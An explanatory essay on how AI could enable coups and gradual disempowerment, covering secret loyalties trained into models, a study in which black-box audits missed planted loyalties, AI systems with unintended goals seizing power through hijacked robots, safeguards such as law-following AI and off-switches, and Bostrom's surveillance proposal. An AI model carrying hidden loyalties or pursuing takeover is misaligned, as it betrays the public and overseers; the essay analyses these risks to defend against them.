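1. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to use force for them, officials to carry out their policies and workers to keep the economy running.
2. These people can refuse, resign, strike or warn others, which limits what a ruler can do.
3. AI and robots could eventually do their jobs.
4. Developers can build machines that obey one person or a small group, whatever the order.
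5. A ruler with enough of these machines would no longer face this check.

Germany's Kapp Putsch is an example of the second step. In March 1920 a rebel naval brigade marched into Berlin, the elected government fled, and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, declared himself chancellor. Many senior civil servants refused to take his orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. A general strike stopped the trains and cut off much of Berlin's water, gas and electricity. Kapp gave up within five days.

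But refusal to obey had also helped Wolfgang Kapp seize Berlin in 1920. The government asked its generals to defend the city, and most of them would not let their troops fire on other soldiers. Machines that obeyed the lawful government might have stopped the rebels on the first night.

Davidson gives a slower example in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025. In Ghana, military rulers handed power back to a more democratic government after discontent spread through much of society. The rulers needed other people's cooperation to make the country work, and automated replacements might have removed that need.

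The need for helpers also makes a plot hard to keep secret. If each helper has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot with 20 helpers has an 82 per cent chance of staying secret, but one with 500 has less than a 1 per cent chance. This calculation assumes that the helpers decide independently, but if one copy of an AI model agrees to help, the other copies probably will too.

### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

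Forethought identifies three risk factors for a coup that uses AI:

- Singular loyalty: leaders openly make AI systems put their orders first. A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and in the rush to deploy them nobody might settle what they should do if an order is illegal.
- Secret loyalty: someone hides the loyalty in a system that seems to serve its users or the public. The head of an AI company could have AI researchers train it into the next generation of models, which could pass it on until such models control weapons.
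- Exclusive access: a few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or hack military systems.

A coup can succeed with only a small part of the army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough. Davidson explains this with the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory that few soldiers want to fight their own side, so they join whoever seems to be winning. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. By the same logic, Davidson argues, a coup might succeed if 10 per cent of military AI systems were loyal to the plotters and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis.

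Established democracies seldom have military coups. Davidson thinks they are more vulnerable to an elected leader who gradually removes the checks on their own power, as happened in Venezuela. Such a leader needs officials to carry out each step and has to give them some justification, which an AI system that simply followed instructions would not need. In 2019, well before modern language models, Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* listed help with "principal-agent loyalty problems" among AI's advantages for autocrats, meaning that AI reduces the risk of subordinates not doing what the ruler wants.

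### Automatic enforcement of every rule

Police officers cooperate selectively even in ordinary times, for instance by ignoring most people who cross the road against a red light. The July 2026 essay from Schneier on Security predicts systems that would enforce any rule the way speed cameras enforce speed limits. They would recognise the offender, issue a fine at once and alert the authorities.

Suppose a city fines people $50 for crossing against the light, and someone does it twice a week. Today that person will probably never pay a fine, but with perfect enforcement they would owe $5,200 a year. Lawmakers set such fines expecting the police to catch very few people, so automated enforcement could make the law far harsher without anyone voting for it.

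The essay's main concern is moral change. Behaviour can become acceptable while it is still illegal, because some people break the law and others see that the behaviour does little harm. The essay's examples are same-sex relationships and marijuana. In 2007, near the peak of enforcement, American police made about 870,000 marijuana arrests, but roughly 25 million people used the drug that year. Most users escaped punishment, so their friends and relatives could see how they lived.

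Strict enforcement can also speed up reform. Ulysses Grant said on becoming president in 1869 that nothing gets a bad law repealed as effectively as enforcing it strictly. Voters who each owed thousands of dollars in jaywalking fines would probably get the law changed within months. But this works only if a law burdens many voters. A law against same-sex relationships burdens a minority, who cannot win a vote alone and would find it much harder to win others over if they had to hide. The essay is convincing about such minorities, but it goes too far in suggesting that social progress would become impossible, since people also change their minds through argument and by watching countries with different laws.

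A would-be autocrat is more likely to enforce rules selectively than to fine everyone, which would anger their own supporters. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully, and that cheap AI labour would let them use these powers against opponents. If cameras record at least one offence a month by nearly every driver, an official can find a lawful reason to punish almost anyone.

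### Gradual dependence on AI

AI systems could also end up with the power themselves, without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people both because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people's work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

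If AI did most of the work, companies would depend less on workers and governments would depend less on taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments have less need to listen to their citizens. Each step could look sensible, because a company that replaced its accountants would save money and a ministry that let AI draft its rules would work faster. Companies and ministries that held back would fall behind those that used AI.

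Trying to fix one problem can make another worse. For example, a government could prevent poverty by taxing AI companies and giving the money to people who had lost their jobs. But citizens would then depend on the government for income, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most of them no longer work, but politicians court them because they vote. However, votes protect people only as long as officials, judges and soldiers would refuse to serve a government that ignored an election. If machines did those jobs too, votes would protect people only to the extent that the machines also refused to serve such a government.

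Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes the slide worse but leave out feedback that slows it, such as organised political resistance. Jedlička expects the mere prospect of very advanced AI to cause major social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

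Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that people may notice the problem and still fail to coordinate, because companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička is probably right that a smooth decline is unlikely. But a strike only threatens an employer who needs the strikers, so opposition would have the best chance before automation has gone far.

Sensors and actuators would deepen the dependence on machines. A government could use cameras and meters to detect shortages or unrest without local officials or a free press, and automated utilities and police could respond without human staff. Returning to manual operation would also become harder as staff forgot how to run the equipment.

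But relying on AI for many decisions isn't enough to cause a catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that people are permanently disempowered only if they also lose every realistic way of regaining control. A country that can still overrule or replace its AI systems has not reached that point. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes and requiring human oversight of critical ones. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that gave up its benefits would fall behind those that did not.

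### AI systems with goals of their own

An AI system might instead take power deliberately because its training gave it goals its developers did not intend. It would not need to hate anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that more resources and freedom of action can help with many goals, although this doesn't mean every capable AI will seek them.

An AI that can only write messages has to get people to act for it by persuading, paying or tricking them, and they can refuse. Actuators would let it act directly, and sensors would let it see whether its plan was working. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under an enemy's control. In their worst case, a hostile state or a rogue AI uses hijacked vehicles and drones to attack a major port and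 keep out the emergency services. They still think the benefits of robots will usually outweigh the risks, and recommend compulsory security standards and specialised designs. A robot that can only mow lawns is much less useful to a hijacker than one that can drive a lorry.

Killing everyone would be far harder than an attack of that kind. Michael Vermeer of RAND argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that human extinction would be difficult to bring about. According to a summary of RAND's research by The Sociable, a technology news site, an AI would need the goal of causing extinction, access to key physical systems, the ability to keep running without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. AI Impacts, a research group, says that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants it depends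 on.

The need for people to maintain machines is a strong argument against AI causing human extinction but a weaker one against an AI takeover, since an AI in control could keep people working in the power plants. It could pay them, threaten them or hide who was giving the orders.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the path to disaster as a chain. Something harmful has to happen in the real world, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it and destroy the chance of recovery. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest. If there were five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of disaster would be about 3 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance at each step, it would be about 33 per cent. Nobody can estimate the probability of each step accurately enough to choose between these figures, which helps explain why informed people disagree so widely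 about the danger.

### How well the premises hold

The third step, that machines could replace people, isn't yet true of most physical work, because robots still fail at many ordinary tasks. But a drone can frighten a crowd without hands, and software can read messages or choose whom to arrest without a robot. Cost may not protect people from replacement for long either. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and that mass production could bring this below $1.

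Machines also need maintenance. Suppose a ruler had 10,000 robot soldiers that each worked 16 hours a day and needed an hour of a technician's time for every ten hours of use. Keeping them running would take 2,000 technicians on eight-hour shifts, who could strike. The ruler would also need chips and spare parts, many of them from countries that might refuse to sell. Needing technicians and suppliers is a bigger obstacle to keeping power than to seizing it. Kapp's coup lasted less than a week, and an army of robots could probably run that long on charged batteries and stored parts.

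Systems from rival suppliers won't all obey the same person, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone could control a whole government's AI. Davidson replies that the other systems only have to stay passive. That is plausible for the first hours of a coup, but less so later, when the new rulers would need tax offices, courts and power plants to cooperate.

Another objection is that politics matters more than technology. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019), an index for the Carnegie Endowment, found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. It was more common in advanced democracies (51 per cent) than in closed autocracies (37 per cent). Feldstein concluded that whether a country uses the technology for repression depends most on the quality of its governance. That conclusion is a judgement, because the index did not separate lawful from unlawful use or measure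 harm. It is still reasonable, since the same kind of camera is used for very different purposes in London and Xinjiang.

However, the conclusion may not hold after widespread automation, because good governance depends partly on judges, officials and police officers refusing improper orders. If machines replaced them, a country could lose this protection even if its constitution stayed the same.

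The argument doesn't require full automation either. A ruler who needs 1,000 loyal people instead of 100,000 can choose them more carefully and pay them better. Modest evidence of such a shift comes from China, where local police hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition. But the need for human cooperation has never reliably protected unpopular minorities. The campaign in Xinjiang still relied on huge numbers of officials, and most of them did as they were told.

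### Machines that obey the law first

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents refuse illegal orders, even from the people they work for. In Lawfare they contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are completely loyal and willing to break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues would require AI that does important government work to respect a core of constitutional and criminal law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal builds on the law of agency, which assumes that a human agent has a duty to obey the law whatever the employer wants. The threat of punishment helps enforce that duty on people, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that it may not deter AI agents, so developers would have to build in respect for the law.

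This would probably work best against a military coup, which is plainly illegal, but it would work less well against an elected leader who controls parliament and can change the law first. Davidson also points out that current American law might allow military robots that simply follow the president's orders.

Someone must also decide what the law means in a crisis. Forethought considers having AI follow a committee's rulings, but then the committee could seize power. If AI followed the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, they would have too much power. If it relied on its own reading, it might accept a loophole nobody had foreseen. Forethought's most confident advice is to test models on a very large number of difficult cases before deployment.

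Robots' refusal to join a coup may not be enough to stop it. If 90 per cent of an army's robots refused to join but also refused to resist, the other 10 per cent might win. Robots that fought back on their own judgement would be dangerous, because they might mistake a lawful government for an unlawful one. Forethought suggests that AI systems should alert several independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. People would then decide whether to resist, but they would still need some means of doing so.

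### Published rules, audits and several suppliers

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Forethought wants similar documents for military and government AI, with the full version going to several independent bodies and an edited one to the public. Outsiders could see whether a system is meant to put a president's orders above the law. Publication doesn't prove that the model follows its rules, and a government could still have received a different version.

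Auditors need to do more than question a model to find hidden loyalties. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted loyalties in test models and found that audits from the outside mostly missed them, while checks of the training data caught them. Governments should therefore give auditors access to training data before a model goes into military use. The AI company's leaders shouldn't decide what the auditors see, because they are best placed to plant a loyalty.

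Buying from several suppliers limits the damage if one of them is disloyal. But if three companies each provided a third of an army's robots, any one of them would control far more than Davidson's 10 per cent. Keeping every company's share below that would take at least 11 equal suppliers, more than most countries could find. The 10 per cent is only an illustration, but it suggests that using several suppliers helps mainly if the other machines would detect and block an attack. The suppliers also need to use different AI models, or a hidden loyalty in a shared model could affect them all.

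### Keeping people in coercive roles

Forethought tentatively suggests a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising. It also suggests that junior officers each command a small group of machines. If each officer controlled 20, an army of 10,000 robots would need 500 officers. A general planning a coup would have to involve many officers, and any of them could refuse or raise the alarm.

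This is probably the most dependable safeguard, because outsiders can count officers much more easily than they can prove what a neural network will do. Governments could apply the same principle to arrests, detention and cutting off someone's power or bank account. The safeguard would cost money, and in a war it might make an army slower than its enemy. It also works only if officers can refuse safely, which officials in Xinjiang could not do.

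Forethought also proposes a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that works independently of their AI. Whoever held it could disarm the country, so the switch would need several keyholders, as in the shared controls researchers have proposed for AI chips.

A leader set on taking power could try to abolish any of these rules. Forethought answers that many leaders seize power only if they see an easy opportunity, and that politicians who don't know who will govern next have a reason to protect themselves now. Having human staff also helps, because a leader who wanted to replace 500 officers with obedient machines would have to do it while those officers still commanded the robots.

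## Bostrom's case for universal surveillance and the replies

AI could make rulers more dangerous to their citizens by freeing them from the need for soldiers and officials. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, considered the danger from individuals in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argued that they might one day be able to cause so much destruction that governments would have to watch everyone, all the time, to stop them.

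### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck, and it can't put a ball back after drawing it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could persuade other physicists to keep quiet only by telling them why, which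 would spread the secret. Governments could not confiscate all the world's glass and metal. Before long, hundreds of people might each destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for ransom.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. Three conditions leave the world exposed:

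- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

Watching individuals would not help with every black ball. If a new weapon gave a large advantage to whichever state struck first, the danger would come from governments, which might even become more warlike if they had better control over their citizens. Surveillance matters most when a lone attacker or a small group can cause mass destruction.

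### Why the easier remedies fall short

Bostrom thinks stopping all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe. The threat of punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Reducing the number of would-be attackers helps less than one might expect, because nobody knows how many it would take to destroy civilisation. The number might be one, 1,000 or a million. If it is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), halving the number of attackers covers 0.3 of one range. If there are three to six such ranges, halving the attackers prevents disaster in 5 to 10 per cent of cases, which matches Bostrom's estimate.

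That leaves stopping attackers before they act, and every country would have to do it. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters terrorists. His argument for surveillance therefore leads to an argument for some form of global government that could overrule it.

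### What he recommends

Most of this argument is conditional. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it does not. He does not judge whether the case for universal surveillance outweighs the case against it. Futurism reported that he spoke of "huge downsides" and "massive risks" at a TED conference. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as closer oversight of biology laboratories.

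But Bostrom does say that the hypothesis is a reason to strengthen surveillance. He adds that a blogger might publish a simple recipe for mass destruction with only hours or days of warning, while a monitoring system would take years to build, so governments might need to build one in advance and keep it on standby. A critic who wrote the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in a comment that Bostrom "explicitly advocates" worldwide surveillance if such black balls exist. That is slightly too strong, since he leaves open whether the drawbacks would be too great. But his argument about timing would give a government a reason to start building before anyone had found a black ball.

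### The freedom tag and its price

Bostrom calls his imagined system the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a device around the neck, to which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in several directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches it and can ask the wearer to explain or show more. The officer can also send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Other people and AI systems watch the officers for abuse.

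Bostrom said that if the price of monitoring one person fell to around $140 a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He did not estimate the actual cost, but he expected cheaper cameras, storage and computing, and better AI, to make this possible soon. He also thought the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which was under 1 per cent of world GDP only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries.

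The price of AI analysis was still above this threshold in late 2026. One of Google's cheaper models costs 11 cents per hour of video, so analysing one camera's footage for all 8,760 hours of a year would cost about $950, or $7.6 trillion for eight billion people. A budget of $140 would buy about three and a half hours of analysis a day and leave nothing for the tags, the network or the staff. However, simple software in the tag could skip hours when the wearer was asleep or sitting still, and prices may keep falling.

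AI has changed other assumptions since 2019. Software can't be trained on footage of a weapon that doesn't exist yet, but models that follow written instructions can now look for one from a description. Bostrom pictured vast offices of people reviewing recordings. AI could now do much of that work, which would save money but also remove officers who might refuse an improper order. The same models may help attackers who lack expertise, which makes the vulnerable world hypothesis more plausible.

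### 800,000 false alarms a day

If the system gave one false alarm per person every 10,000 days (about 27 years), a population of eight billion would produce 800,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing them would be affordable, taking about 12,000 full-time officers at five minutes per alarm. Recognising a real plot among them would be much harder. Face matching has the same problem on a far smaller scale.

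Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the group that nothing can deter. One in a million is 8,000 people worldwide. If each made one attempt in ten years, there would be about two real plots a day, or one for every 365,000 false alarms. An officer who reviewed 96 alarms a shift would probably stop expecting real plots, because one would come up only about once in 17 years.

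Sending the police to every alarm would mean 292 million visits a year to innocent people. If officers dismissed more of the alarms, they would sometimes dismiss a real one. Missing 1 per cent of the 800 plots a year would let eight succeed. Civilisation might survive the loss of eight cities a year for a while, but one successful attack with a disease that could kill billions would be enough to destroy it.

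Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter. In this example, that would be 80,000 innocent people a year. Even for that ratio, officers would have to dismiss more than 99.9 per cent of the false alarms without dismissing any real ones. The false alarms would also fall unevenly, since a farmer who stores fertiliser or a student who grows bacteria might set one off every month, while most office workers never would.

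### Misuse and permanent tyranny

Bostrom accepts that a universal surveillance system could protect despots from rebellion, and calls a version kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". He points out that his argument only supports suppressing acts that an overwhelming majority condemns. But a system that can find bomb-makers can also find dissidents, and if it uses a model that follows written instructions, the operator might only have to add a sentence to make it look for them.

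Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might keep a frightened government from rushing to build a more dangerous one in a crisis. This is plausible, since governments often expand their powers after an attack. But the careful project would also be available to whoever took office during the crisis, and other governments might copy it without the safeguards.

The economist Bryan Caplan had examined the risk of permanent tyranny a decade earlier in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. He asked why the worst regimes of the twentieth century had not lasted. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, even while millions of their people starved, and their systems softened only when less ruthless successors took over. Caplan concluded that the main weakness of totalitarian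 rule is succession. Officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, so some who rose to the top no longer believed in the system.

Caplan therefore thought surveillance would help a regime root out dissent but was unlikely to make it last longer, because the Soviet Union after Stalin had kept its people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He saw secret sceptics inside the ruling party as the real threat to the regime. He worried more about brain scans that could expose such people, drugs that made the population docile, and treatments that kept a dictator alive indefinitely. AI may weaken his conclusion, since a system that monitored every conversation among officials could expose some sceptics. But an ambitious sceptic could still keep quiet for years, as long as nobody could read thoughts.

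Caplan worried most about world government, because it would remove the freer countries that made officials doubt their own system. He gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if only one country remained. On these figures, a world government would be worth the risk only if it cut the chance of a comparably bad catastrophe by about 25 percentage points. Caplan admitted that the numbers involve guesswork, but judging by them, he would object more strongly to Bostrom's global government than to Bostrom's tags.

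The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, notes that a lasting totalitarian regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. No totalitarian state has come close. That record is reassuring about the risk of conquest. It is less reassuring about a system that countries built together to protect themselves, because they would already have given up much of the independence that a conqueror would have to take by force.

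### Privacy and dissent

Bostrom accepts that universal surveillance could encourage self-censorship and deprive people with unpopular beliefs of the protection of anonymity. Self-censorship can also make a government worse at avoiding disasters. Caplan observes that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to pass on bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Surveillance meant to prevent one catastrophe could therefore make others more likely if it made people afraid to warn of them.

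The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 book with Bostrom, argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that oppression could also create the attackers surveillance is meant to stop. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. A novel is weak evidence, but the mechanism is believable. The effect would have to be large to matter much, since by the earlier arithmetic even doubling the number of would-be attackers would lead to disaster in only another 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

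### Controlling materials and laboratories

Real nuclear weapons are a good argument for narrower measures, because a bomb needs scarce material that governments can guard while leaving most people alone. Bostrom proposes a similar approach for biology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. Suppliers could check their customers' identities, and laboratories could vet staff who work with dangerous organisms. If a million people worldwide did such work and wore the tags on duty, the same error rate would produce 100 false alarms a day instead of 800,000.

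He also recommends speeding up protective technologies, such as outbreak monitoring and air filters, and slowing down dangerous ones. Enriching uranium more cheaply with lasers, for example, might slightly reduce the price of nuclear energy but would make bombs easier to build. Ćirković would go further and map possible technologies to find the black balls before anyone draws them. Such a map would help governments decide what to restrict, but it would be just as useful to an attacker who stole it.

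Narrow controls would not work against a dangerous invention whose ingredients were as common as glass and batteries. How much that matters depends on how likely such an invention is. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. Narrow controls are useful whether Bostrom or Hanson is right, and a government that abused them would gain power over laboratories but not over everyone's conversations.

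### Letting a system answer only one question

Bostrom suggests that "structured transparency" could make surveillance harder to abuse. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for systems that allow a desired use of information while preventing others. A sniffer dog, for example, can indicate whether a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside. By contrast, a surveillance video used to check whether a suspect was in a shop also shows everyone else who was there.

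Smart electricity meters show how a computer can imitate the dog. Detailed readings can reveal when a family is at home and even which television channel they are watching, but an electricity company planning its supply may need only the total for the street. Suppose three homes use 3, 5 and 7 units. Each meter splits its reading into two random-looking numbers that add up to the true figure, and sends them to two separate servers:

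| Home | True reading | Sent to server A | Sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| 2 | 5 | −4 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 3 |

Each server publishes only its own total, and 12 plus 3 gives the correct total, 15. Neither server can work out what any one home used, as long as the meters choose the random numbers properly. This is a simple form of secure multi-party computation. Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets a single computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

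The answers can still reveal too much. If the company asks for the total for 100 homes and then the total for 99 of them, subtraction gives the last home's reading. Differential privacy prevents this by adding a small random error to each answer, but it works only if the system also limits the number of questions. Digital signatures can prove that the readings came from real meters, and other cryptographic proofs can show an auditor that the servers did the right calculation.

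Police could use similar methods. The detectives in Cleveland wanted to know which car had been near several robberies. A system could compare encrypted plate records from each scene and reveal only the plates recorded at every scene, so nobody could use it to browse a driver's movements over the past month.

Universal monitoring would be much harder to protect this way. Analysing ordinary video already costs too much for Bostrom's budget, and analysing encrypted video takes far more computing. A tag could instead analyse its own video and send only an alarm. But an officer usually has to see the recording to judge whether an alarm is real, so in the earlier example officers would still watch recordings of 800,000 innocent people a day.

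Cryptography also leaves people to decide which questions are acceptable. A system that can answer "who is building a weapon?" can also answer "who went to yesterday's protest?", and its encryption would protect both searches equally well. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this when they ask for whom a flow of information is ideal. A parliament could publish the list of permitted questions and require a court, the opposition and a privacy group to approve any change, with each holding a separate cryptographic key. As with shared control of AI chips, the keyholders would have to be independent. If the same ministry owned both of the electricity company's servers, it could order their numbers combined and see every home's reading.
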